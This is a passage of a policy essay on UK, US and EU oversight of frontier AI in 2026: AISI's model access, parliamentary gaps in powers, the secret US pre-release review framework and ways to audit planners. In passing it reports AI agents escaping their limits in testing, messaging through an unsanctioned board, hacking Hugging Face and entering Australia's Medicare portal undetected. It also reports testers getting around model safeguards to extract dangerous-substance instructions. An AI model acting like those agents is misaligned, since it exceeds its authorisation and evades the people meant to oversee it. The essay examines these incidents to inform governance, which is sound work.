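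That autumn the institute lost some of this access for a reason unrelated to its competence. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. An American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models. Stan reports that Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

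On 12 October, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. The same day, Narayan announced that AISI had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that the institute went without access for 17 days. That is the time between the first news report of the request, on 24 September, and the first report of its reversal. The real gap was probably longer, because Anthropic had already withheld a model by 24 September.

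In seventeen days, time horizons grow by about 11% at the pace METR recently measured, and a developer could easily release a model. More worrying for planners, AISI's access went from patchy to nearly complete, then stopped and started again, without any change in British law. A plan that relies on AISI to notice a dangerous ability before release therefore also relies on the companies and on whichever US administration is in office.

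### The ten gaps

On 18 November a cross-party committee of MPs pointed out that Britain has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises AISI's work but notes that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee that a company will submit a model, disclose an incident, or act when its safety assessment differs from the institute's.

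The committee named ten gaps. The right-hand column below shows what ministers had offered on each by the end of November. A dash means that neither the September statement nor the Prime Minister's announcement of 30 November contains a specific measure for that gap.

| Gap in the British framework | What ministers had offered by 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm, and risk thresholds | AISI will publish details of new international standards for discussion |
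| Statutory access to models | A request that companies work with AISI |
| Independent verification of safety claims | A principle that independent experts should be able to check |
| Controls on training, containment and use inside the company | Official security advice on AI agents |
| Evidence of safety before release | – |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Planned amendments to a cyber security bill |
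| Power to restrict or halt deployment | – |
| Safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | A principle that AI should stay out of the hands of bad actors |
| Liability and redress | – |
| Protection for whistleblowers | – |

Some of these gaps make others worse. If companies have no duty to report incidents, officials may not know that a model needs checking. Officials without access to the model cannot verify what the developer tells them about it. A power to halt deployment would be of little use without incident reports or access, because a company could challenge the order and officials would have little evidence to defend it.

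The fourth gap is access to models before release. Most proposals for testing cover models about to go on sale, but the summer's agents were still in testing or development when they escaped their limits. A government that could inspect models only at release would have been too late.

The committee thought that filling the gaps one by one would not be enough. It recommended combining targeted rules with a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. It also wanted the government to explain how the old and new laws would fit together. That seems wise, because ten separate fixes could leave a developer answering to several regulators, each assuming another was in charge.

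### What ministers have said

The government has moved slowly towards compulsory rules during 2026, mostly on reporting. In April Narayan was asked about requiring independent safety assessments before anyone develops AI with dangerous offensive abilities. He replied that, for nearly all AI, regulation should apply where people use a system, and that AISI's role was to build evidence, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Regulation at the point of use suits a tool that screens job applicants, because an employment regulator can examine it in use, but not a model whose weights someone could steal before any customer has used it.

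On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), followed an incident in which OpenAI agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In his statement three days later, Narayan did not answer her question or promise any power over access to models.

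The Defence Investment Plan includes £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and the other to build a government team that can respond to incidents involving AI agents. The second should help to fill a gap that Mengesha and colleagues identified. The National Cyber Security Centre has also published advice on running AI agents safely.

The first promise of new legal duties came on 12 October, when Narayan said that the government would amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with loss of control of AI (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). The changes would cover reporting of serious incidents and near misses, and would ensure that somebody could properly review them. Including near misses is valuable because disasters are too rare for officials to learn much from them alone.

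Many details were still undecided. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that how useful the duty is will depend on which organisations the law covers and how it defines an incident. She also pointed to an OpenAI agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal, an intrusion that took months to detect and disclose. The bill requires organisations to report serious cyber attacks within 24 hours, but they can't report an attack they haven't noticed. Baker therefore wants companies to monitor what their agents do as they run. Her company sells security software and would benefit from such a rule, but the Medicare case supports her argument.

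On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AISI had written to him the day before. The institute believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it (Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). It also said that today's safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

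Burnham responded with four principles, which he wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt during Britain's presidency in 2027. People should stay in control of AI, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and AI should benefit the public. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. For now, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) only asks the companies to be transparent and offers them AISI's help evaluating their models.

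Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee behind *Guardrails for growth*, welcomed the principles but asked whether the companies would go along with them, given how much Anthropic had redacted from METR's recent study. Burnham replied that some people in the labs were worried and had told him intervention was needed. That may well be true, but it is as much a reason to legislate as to trust the labs.

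Governments normally reply to a select committee within two months, so a full answer on the ten gaps is not due until January 2027. Any new law would take longer. Narayan told Parliament that the length of cyber tasks that models can reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend. If a law took a year to pass, models could by then handle tasks about five times as long, even at the five-month doubling rate (2^(12/5) ≈ 5.3).

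### Would more money or more power have made the difference?

Several events of 2026 give some idea of which shortage matters most, such as the launch of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a peer telling the House of Lords that AISI had found ways around the models' safeguards before the launch, including ways to extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic released the models anyway. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models.

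Launching a model after such a finding is not necessarily reckless, since a developer can fix a weakness or watch for people exploiting it. But the testers had done their job, and having more of them would not have changed the outcome. AISI lacked a statutory power to delay or prevent a launch in Britain, which the peer wanted it to have.

More money would not have restored AISI's access in September, and a British law might not have either. Anthropic had offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations, so a rule that applied to models on sale in Britain would not have covered it. A broader rule would have forced the company to choose between obeying British law and complying with a request from the American government. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concedes that American and Chinese firms develop most of the advanced models, and do so outside Britain's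 jurisdiction.

A statutory right of access would be more useful in ordinary times, when no foreign government objects and the developer wants British customers. It would stop a company from skipping the tests because its launch date was close or the last results had been embarrassing. A reasonable argument against it is that AISI's testers benefit from engineers who explain how a model works and warn them where to look, while a company that has to cooperate may send its lawyers and do the legal minimum. The committee wants to protect voluntary cooperation as well as strengthen it. One way to do both would be to keep the present arrangement and use a legal power only if a developer refuses.

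Staff and money made more difference where the government was doing the work itself. Tighter monitoring might have prevented AISI's incident. In late November, attackers hit the Department for Work and Pensions, and the Prime Minister said the speed and nature of the attack suggested they had used AI. A department with enough staff and money can improve its defences without anyone's permission.

So a shortage of expertise and money is only part of the problem. It limits what the state can do by itself, but more of either would help much less with tasks that need a company's cooperation, including getting the most important warnings about frontier AI.

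### Europe's different shortage

Since August 2026 the European Union's AI Office has held many of the powers that British MPs want for their own country, but in December 2025 Negele and colleagues concluded that Europe lacked "sufficient strategic awareness" of progress at the frontier. To make use of a power to demand documents, officials need to know which ones to ask for and be able to understand them. Negele and colleagues also found that Europe was behind on key measures of competitiveness and had little leverage over the AI supply chain.

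The proposed AGI Preparedness Report would address how Europe can profit from AGI while remaining sovereign, how its institutions and societies can prepare for rapid change, and how it can contribute to international stability. A lead author with technical credibility and the highest political standing would work with a small team of experts and be free to write an independent analysis. The author would deliver the report within about six months and present it to the heads of government.

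The best features of this plan are its speed and its political sponsorship. At the recent pace measured by METR, the time horizon of the leading models would roughly triple in six months, so a two-year inquiry would be out of date by the time it was published. Europe already has plenty of strategies, and its leaders are more likely to act on one they have had to discuss in person.

A report could raise awareness but would do little to increase Europe's leverage. If the leading developers are all abroad, even a well-informed Commission would depend on their wish to sell to European customers. That gives the Commission considerable leverage as long as the companies want the sales more than they dislike the conditions. It would have less in a scenario like GO-Science's Take-Off, where the best systems are not on general sale.

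### Slow adoption inside government

Most of the argument about capacity concerns people who can test AI, but *The AI Adoption Gap*, by the research organisation Forethought, is about how much officials use it. It argues that the US federal government is adopting AI more slowly than the private sector, and that the gap will grow more harmful as AI improves. A government working at human speed might be unable to respond to a crisis that AI had caused or accelerated. Democratic oversight could also weaken if companies and other groups had far better AI tools than the officials and legislators meant to oversee them.

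Forethought favours measures that make government adoption of AI both faster and safer, such as hiring technical staff, simplifying procurement, modernising old computer systems and data, and testing AI before using it for high-stakes work. Hasty adoption could put unsafe systems into important jobs, or let somebody exploit them to steer the government's decisions. Slow adoption now makes hasty adoption later more likely, because a government that has fallen behind may rush to catch up after a crisis.

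British experience with cyber security supports part of this argument. Burnham told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. AI has also helped defenders. Muncaster reports that officials used frontier models in internal hackathons to find more than 400 flaws in public-sector software, which they then repaired. A government that refused to use AI for cyber security would leave attackers to find such flaws first.

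The government could also do more to apply its standards to itself. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill toughens the rules for essential services such as energy and water, but ministers have so far promised only to review whether it should also cover government services. The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions is a good reason to include them.

The case is weaker outside cyber security. An AI system that finds software flaws does not help a minister decide whether to halt a model, and drafting letters with a chatbot does not prepare a department for an AI emergency. Forethought's argument is strongest for the few tasks where the outcome depends on speed, such as detecting an intrusion or tracing an escaped agent. A government could use AI for those tasks first and adopt it more slowly elsewhere.

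Forethought also recommends preparing for failure. If the federal government became largely ineffective, private bodies or other countries might have to take over some of its functions, or work with AI companies directly on safety. If it suddenly rushed to adopt AI, teams of experts on standby could join it on secondment. Keeping experts on standby is cheap and sensible. Planning for others to take over public functions would be hard for any government to adopt as policy, because it would have to plan for its own failure, and an outside body that took over those functions might not be accountable to anyone.

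### Shared tests and borrowed experts

Governments that cannot hire enough specialists can share the work. AISI publishes Inspect, its software for testing AI models, for free, and other national institutes use it, including the American one. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. Burnham has now offered AISI's expertise to other countries. Sharing saves each new institute from building everything again and lets institutes compare results.

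Sharing tools does not give anyone access to a model to use them on. It could also spread mistakes, because institutes that all used the same software and tests would all miss the same danger. Cavanaugh and Camilleri hope that Inspect will become the industry standard and that Britain will certify private firms to test AI for critical infrastructure. That would add many more testers than the state could employ, but the government would still need people with enough expertise to judge the firms.

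Secondments could also run in the other direction. Burnham suggested that independent experts might work inside the AI labs, and METR has already tried this at Anthropic. Anthropic redacted much of the result, so an official in the same position would need a guarantee that the company could not stop urgent findings from reaching ministers.

### Dependence on industry

The people who understand frontier AI best mostly work for the companies that build it, or used to. IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus* reports that a House of Lords committee warned that this created a risk of "inadvertent regulatory capture and groupthink". Officials can come to share an industry's assumptions simply because everyone they consult holds them. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British institute at the time, was also concerned that private companies were defining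 the frontier of the technology themselves.

Critics of groupthink disagree about which way it skews the debate on AI. The Lords committee thought the debate had paid too much attention to catastrophe and too little to immediate problems. Some critics suspect that former industry staff play down the dangers of AI, and others suspect that they exaggerate its power. Recruiting from universities, hospitals, the armed forces and the civil service as well as from AI companies would be a sensible precaution against both.

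Money and equipment can create dependence as well. The government is putting £100 million into a new AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic are to give it up to £200 million in credits for their models. The credits may save taxpayers a lot of money, since the lab needs frontier models and would otherwise have to buy them. But if the lab builds its work around two companies' models, it would find it awkward to conclude that those models were a biological risk, and the work would be expensive to continue if the credits ran out.

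AISI's position is similar, because it needs the goodwill of the companies it assesses. There is little sign so far that this has made it timid. It published an account of its own failure in the summer, and its November letter to the Prime Minister did not read like promotion for AI developers. But that letter was about AI in general. A harder test would be announcing, in the week of a launch, that one company's new model was too dangerous to release, when the institute would need that company's permission to see the next one.

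## Who holds the planners to account?

Voters, auditors and legislators usually judge a government by its results, but plans for very advanced AI may not produce any for years. The officials who wrote a plan could leave long before anyone can tell whether it was good. Britain's 2011 strategy for pandemic influenza was still in force when COVID-19 arrived in 2020. By then, both the prime minister and the health secretary had changed twice.

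Success can be as hard to judge as failure. In the late 1990s governments and companies spent heavily on fixing computers that might misread the year 2000. Very little went wrong on 1 January, and people still disagree about whether the repairs averted a disaster or were mostly unnecessary. An official who prevented an AI emergency could face the same disagreement, probably when the next budget was being set.

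Much of the evidence about frontier AI is also secret, because it could help attackers or because it belongs to a company. The public documents contain no commitments. The GO-Science scenarios leave out government policy, and the OECD's scenarios are not official views. Legislators can ask what a ministry did after reading such a document, but the ministry was not required to act on it.

### The Pentagon's committee on AGI

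In December 2025 the US Congress ordered the Department of Defense to set up a steering committee to plan for AGI. The order is part of the annual defence authorization act, and its text is in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The Deputy Secretary of Defense chairs the committee jointly with the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior officer in the armed forces. The other members include the deputy heads of the armed services, the under secretaries for purchasing, research, intelligence and finance, and the department's chief AI officer.

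Their main task is to write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that approach or reach AGI. They also have to forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, assess whether adversaries are pursuing it, and prepare defences against its use. Their strategy must explain how people could override AI on the battlefield, estimate the money and staff the department would need, and set measurable goals.

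The committee must meet at least once every three months. The Deputy Secretary must send its findings to the defence committees in Congress by 31 January 2027, in an unclassified report that may have a classified annex, and must publish the unclassified part.

The idea came from *Senate Bill 2604* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which Senator Mike Rounds introduced in July 2025. Congress kept the bill's deadlines, including the committee's expiry on 31 December 2027. It added the quarterly meetings and the duties on human control, and it dropped the definition of AGI, as Kraus (2026) points out in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. The bill's definition was much the same as GO-Science's. Without it, the committee could choose a very demanding definition and conclude that AGI is too distant to need much planning. But the duty to write a policy covers anything more advanced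 than today's AI, so the committee would still have work to do.

The department was supposed to establish the committee by 1 April 2026. Three months later, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public material showing that it had done so or that the committee had met. They did not think this was necessarily a cause for concern, because the law does not require the department to announce either step.

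That omission is a weakness in the law, since Congress set a deadline without giving itself a way to see whether the department had met it. The same act creates a team to assess the department's AI models, and it does require a briefing within 30 days of each of that team's main milestones, including its creation.

Even if the steering committee started on time, it may meet only three or four times before its report is due. It has no staff or budget of its own. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its busy members will send subordinates, who may write a report that satisfies Congress and leave the hard disagreements for later. But they think one or two persistent legislators could make a difference. In March Senator Jim Banks asked the department to brief congressional staff on its plans within 60 days.

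The report will go to a new Congress less than a month into its term. The committee will then have 11 months left and nothing more to deliver. At the recent pace measured by METR, the time horizons of the best models would grow about eightfold in that time, so the report could need rewriting before the committee expires. Congress could use its next annual defence act to extend the committee or require an update. The House Rules Committee (2026) received an amendment in June that would instead add an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the department's chief AI officer. That would start a second planning effort in the same department before the existing committee had reported.

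### What can a panel from one department check?

The committee can check some things that no outsider could. The under secretary for intelligence can bring classified estimates of Chinese progress, and the comptroller can work out what a plan would cost. The service chiefs' deputies can find out whether the Army and the Navy are planning for the same future. The members are also senior enough to change budgets as well as recommend changes.

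But the committee's members are badly placed to judge their own department. In January 2026 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, released a strategy that treats moving too slowly on AI as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. Kraus notes that the strategy is more tolerant of risk than the safety provisions Congress had just passed. Almost everyone on the committee works for Hegseth, and one member is responsible for spreading AI through the department. If they thought the strategy was reckless, they would have to tell Congress so in a report that Hegseth's deputy submits.

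Hegseth could add members from "innovation centers", which could include people from companies and universities. But he would choose them, and companies that sell AI to the armed forces would have a commercial interest in its adoption.

The committee also has no authority over civilian agencies or AI developers. It can plan for a foreign army with AGI, but other departments would be mostly responsible for dealing with mass unemployment or an AI system that escapes from an American company. Congress has created a potentially useful planning body, but someone else will have to check its plans.

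### The American framework for seeing models before release

The steering committee's report will be partly public. The US government has published much less about its arrangements for reviewing new models, though those arrangements already affect what companies release.

The arrangements began with Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and which was published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross it. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners"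 get it, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorize compulsory licensing.

Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The Brennan Center (2026) called the measure a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but the American public also lost access until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. The government approved a broad launch by 8 July.

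The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner, argues that companies can hardly treat the framework as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic. Conner also wrote the October Lawfare article that reached the same conclusion, so the two count as one opinion. But Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, independently called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". He told Semafor, in *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*, that it could be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach.

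Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. A government can reasonably delay a model that is unusually good at breaking into computers. But people outside the executive branch cannot tell whether officials applied a sensible rule to Anthropic or punished a company they were already fighting in court.

### What the government has kept secret

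Agencies finished the framework at the end of July. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), officials went through it with selected companies on 4 August and did not plan to publish it. Researchers, allied governments and companies left out of the meetings would have to guess at its contents. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Companies whose models the government would review had therefore helped shape rules the public could not read.

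According to details leaked to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models and does not clearly define the "state-of-the-art" ability a model needs to qualify. Leaving out open models is surprising, because nobody can recall an open model after a mistake. There may be a good reason for the choice, but legislators cannot find out what it is without the text.

In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was also unclear whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute had just lost access to new American models for at least 17 days.

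The public has also lost some of the information it used to get. Officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the June order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. According to Allen (2026) in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, the group acted because it wants frontier models rigorously tested but objects to officials deciding, without any oversight from Congress or outside experts, which products and customers to approve. The group and the government reached an agreement in September, but the government then refused to produce key documents,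 according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The refusal on 30 October came with an index of what officials found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the 30 records, which total 60 pages.

| Withheld record | Pages | Grounds for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
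| The voluntary framework, dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security; a law on sharing cyber security information; internal deliberation and legal advice |
| A draft of the executive order, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 | National security; the same cyber security law; confidential business information |

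### How strong is the case for secrecy?

Officials have good reasons to keep some of this secret. If they published the classified tests, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and foreign hackers could learn which attacks the National Security Agency can detect. The list of trusted partners is also sensitive, because it comes from companies' confidential customer lists and would show a thief which organisations hold a powerful model that is not yet on sale. The messages about partners make up 46 of the 60 pages, so the security argument applies to most of what the government withheld.

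The argument is weaker for the seven-page framework. In early August a senior official told reporters that it was not classified, but that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to The Next Web. Yet in October the government withheld it on national security grounds, under an exemption that applies only to classified information. Unless officials classified it in the meantime, the two positions conflict. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the matter by early November. A judge could settle it without making the document public, since American courts can inspect disputed documents in private.

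Secrecy about the legal basis is the hardest to defend. The only record officials identified on the subject is the draft order, which includes discussions with government lawyers. Governments routinely keep their lawyers' advice confidential so that the lawyers can be frank, but officials could name the law they are acting under without disclosing that advice or helping hackers.

Secrecy could also make the framework less effective. Semafor reports concern in the industry that companies outside the briefings will not volunteer for a review they know little about. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had warned in July that a voluntary system would have gaps if major developers declined to take part or the definition of a covered model was too narrow. It added that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems creates a target for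 attackers, which is a reason for good security as well as openness.

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, published by Tech Policy Press, proposes a sensible middle course of keeping the tests classified but publishing a simpler screen based on computing power or general ability. Developers would know whether to expect a review without knowing how to pass it. Like the EU's compute threshold, a public screen would catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, so officials would have to update it. Conner wants Congress to go further and give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, subject to compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a vote to overturn the decision.

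For now the administration is adding new arrangements instead of asking Congress for a law. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president defended working with AI companies over regulating them when the White House announced the order and accord on 29 September. Days later Trump chose four officials to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). Congress did write down the Pentagon steering committee's duties to it, though they are weak.

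### Parliament's questions in autumn 2026

British legislators have got more answers in public, but they have no more power to act on them. On 13 October the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who said they had left over safety concerns. The committee then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, before hearing from the AI Security Institute and senior officials. UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes the session.

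This order of witnesses was useful because the companies had to respond to specific criticism from people who had worked in their laboratories, before they could prepare a written defence. The officials then had to answer with the companies' disagreements already on the record. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, said afterwards that the officials had admitted the government had still not decided how or when to act. Five weeks later the committee published its report on the ten gaps in British powers.

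The inquiry will remain open after that report. The committee plans to track what ministers and companies promise, return to questions they have not answered and take further evidence when a decision is near. This deals with one of the main problems in judging long-range plans, because the committee can keep asking a question after the minister who first avoided it has left office. A general election would still interrupt the work, and a new committee could drop it.

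On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, appeared before the Liaison Committee, whose members chair the other Commons committees. The Prime Minister's Office announced that he had asked the AI Security Institute to publish its warning letter that afternoon. It also said he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind over the weekend about what they were seeing in their research. The hearing gave him an occasion to publish a warning that the government might otherwise have kept private for longer.

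But Burnham chose to publish it, and the next prime minister does not have to do the same. The new Cabinet committee on AI may also make the government's reasoning harder to see. Cabinet papers normally stay closed for 20 years, so Parliament can ask Burnham what the committee decided but will probably not see the options it rejected.

Another weakness of select committees is that they depend on witnesses turning up. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, refused to appear before a Commons committee investigating disinformation, and MPs had no practical way to compel a foreign executive who stayed abroad. The AI companies did send people in October, but they might be less willing after an accident, when MPs would most want to hear from them.

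### The chair of ARIA and Anthropic

Scrutiny also has to cover the planners' own interests. Matt Clifford chairs the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on ambitious research. He has advised the prime minister on AI and wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, Britain's main roadmap for the technology. In 2026 Anthropic gave him a global lobbying role, and he intended to remain chair of ARIA.

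Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a September letter to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, published by the House of Commons. She asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to the arrangement, and what would stop commercially valuable information from passing from ARIA to Anthropic. She also asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious to manage by having the person step aside from particular decisions. She requested a reply by 18 September and planned to publish it.

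Onwurah did not accuse Clifford of misusing his position. There is also a case for letting people hold both kinds of job, because few people understand both frontier AI and government well. A rule that excluded everyone with a commercial interest would leave public bodies with less expertise.

Recusal could work if ARIA only occasionally received an application from Anthropic or a competitor, because the chair could leave the room while others decided. It works less well when, as Onwurah notes, much of the agency's research concerns AI or uses it. The chair helps decide which fields the agency supports and how much risk it takes, and those choices affect AI companies even when none of them has applied for a grant. If Clifford stepped aside from every decision that might matter to Anthropic, he could do little of the chair's job.

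Outsiders would also find it hard to check whether recusal was working, because Parliament exempted ARIA from the Freedom of Information Act when it created the agency. Publishing a list of the decisions from which the chair had withdrawn would be an easy improvement. For a role this broad, it would be simpler and better to bar anyone from chairing a public research agency while lobbying for a company in a field that the agency funds.

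### Auditors and inspectors general

Governments already have several ways to check plans whose results are years away. These checks differ mainly in whether reviewers can see secret evidence and whether the government can ignore or remove them.

| Remedy | Access to secrets | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Audit office | Often, with exceptions | Judges delivery more easily than the aims of a policy |
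| Inspector general | Yes, within one department | The president can dismiss the inspector |
| Independent reviewer | Yes, with security clearance | Ministers can reject the advice |
| Closed session for legislators | Yes | Legislators cannot repeat what they learn |
| Published assumptions | No | Officials may make them vague |
| Future-generations body | Rarely | The government can weaken or abolish it |
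| Citizen panel | Rarely | Ministers can pick the advice they like |

Audit offices are the most promising place to start, because they already have staff and legal powers and can examine a plan before anyone knows how it will turn out. The Netherlands Court of Audit found, while the Dutch freshwater programme was still running, that its measures were late and over budget. GAO found that federal agencies had failed to measure both the harm and the probability of AI's risks, which it could do without predicting the future of AI. In early 2027, it could ask similarly plain questions about the Pentagon's steering committee, such as how often it met, who attended and whether anybody costed its strategy.

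Audit can also come too late. Britain's National Audit Office published its report on the government's preparedness for COVID-19 in November 2021, 20 months after the first lockdown began. British law also bars the office from questioning the merits of a policy's objectives. It could examine whether ministers were on course to reach their target of 420 exaFLOPs of computing power, but not whether that target was right.

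Inspectors general work inside American departments, can investigate them without waiting for Congress, and sometimes find things nobody else could. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general concluded that five agency employees had improperly accessed the computer files of Senate staff who were investigating the agency's treatment of prisoners.

Their independence is fragile, however. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the one at the Department of Defense, without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. The Secretary of Defense can also stop an investigation to protect national security, although he must tell Congress. An inspector general is therefore a good check on ordinary waste or misconduct in AI planning, but a poor one on a policy the president cares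 strongly about.

### People who can read the secrets

Some of the evidence about frontier AI will have to stay secret, so at least one independent person should be able to read it. Britain has had such a person for terrorism law for decades. Its Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation is a lawyer from outside government with clearance to see secret material, and ministers must put the reviewer's annual report before Parliament. In 2015 David Anderson, then the reviewer, recommended that judges authorise warrants to intercept communications. Parliament partly followed this advice in 2016 by requiring a judge's approval as well as a minister's.

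A reviewer for frontier AI could read the American tests, or the British institute's results, and report publicly on whether officials were applying them consistently. Public reports can be heavily redacted, as METR's study of Anthropic was, so a statutory reviewer's terms of access would need to include the right to tell legislators what the public version left out.

The main objection is that one reviewer cannot know enough about computer security, biology, economics and military planning. A small panel would be better, though it would have to compete with AI companies and safety institutes for the same experts.

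Legislators can also hear secret evidence themselves, in closed sessions. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill before Congress, would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after receiving a report of a serious incident, according to Tech Policy Press. This would quickly alert somebody outside the executive branch to an emergency.

Legislators who learn something alarming in private may be unable to do much about it in public. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee sent the prime minister its report on Russian interference in October 2019, but the executive controlled the timing of publication, and the committee could not publish the report until July 2020, after a general election. A law on AI briefings could reduce that problem by setting a deadline for publishing an unclassified summary. Congress required the department to publish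 the steering committee's unclassified findings but set no deadline.

### Assumptions that anyone can check

Publishing assumptions costs much less than creating a new body. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility publishes the assumptions behind its official economic forecasts and regularly compares old forecasts with what happened. Its forecasts are often wrong, but economists can see which assumption failed and argue about how to correct it.

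An AI plan could do the same in a page that states how quickly the ministry expects AI to improve, what evidence would change that forecast and which department has to respond. Legislators could then review the page each year, even if every official who wrote it had left. The British compute target has no such page and, as far as the public can see, neither does the American framework.

Scrutiny of this kind could make officials more evasive. If a committee humiliates a minister whenever a forecast turns out wrong, the next forecast will be too vague to be proved wrong. Legislators would do better to ask whether the reasoning was sound when officials wrote it, and to save their criticism for plans that nobody revised after the evidence changed.

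### Bodies that speak for future people, and for present ones

None of these checks represents people who are not yet voters, though several countries have tried to do so. Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993, and the government sends parliament a report on long-term questions once each term. Ministers therefore have to explain their thinking to legislators even when there has been no crisis.

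Wales passed a Well-being of Future Generations Act in 2015 and appointed a commissioner, who advises public bodies on it but cannot overrule ministers. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a large motorway scheme near Newport, which the Welsh government cancelled in 2019. The road's cost and the damage it would have done to wetlands also counted against it, so it is hard to say how much Howe's opinion mattered.

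Such bodies can also disappear. Israel set up a Commission for Future Generations in its parliament in 2001 and let it lapse after one five-year term. Hungary had a separate parliamentary commissioner for future generations from 2008 until the end of 2011, when it moved the role into a general ombudsman's office. Such a body has few defenders when it irritates the government, because the people it represents cannot vote. Finland's committee may have lasted partly because its members are legislators.

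Citizen panels involve people whom experts seldom consult. Organisers select members by lottery, balance them by age, region and background, and give them time to question specialists. In 2017, Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, with 99 members and a chair, recommended changing the country's constitutional ban on abortion. The following year, 66% of voters agreed in a referendum. The panel helped politicians deal with a question they had avoided for decades.

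France's 150-member climate convention went less well. President Macron promised to pass on its proposals "without filter", then rejected or weakened many of them. In 2021 the members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had used their work. Ministers who set up a panel on AI should say beforehand which decisions it could influence and promise a written reply to each recommendation.

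A citizen panel could tell a government how much risk people would accept in return for faster medical research, or whether a hospital should get early access to a powerful model before a bank does. It could not say when AGI will arrive or whether a safety test is any good. Participants in GO-Science's small opinion study put safety ahead of capability, and a panel could then say how much capability people would give up for safety.

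## What happens to oversight if government itself runs or depends on such systems?

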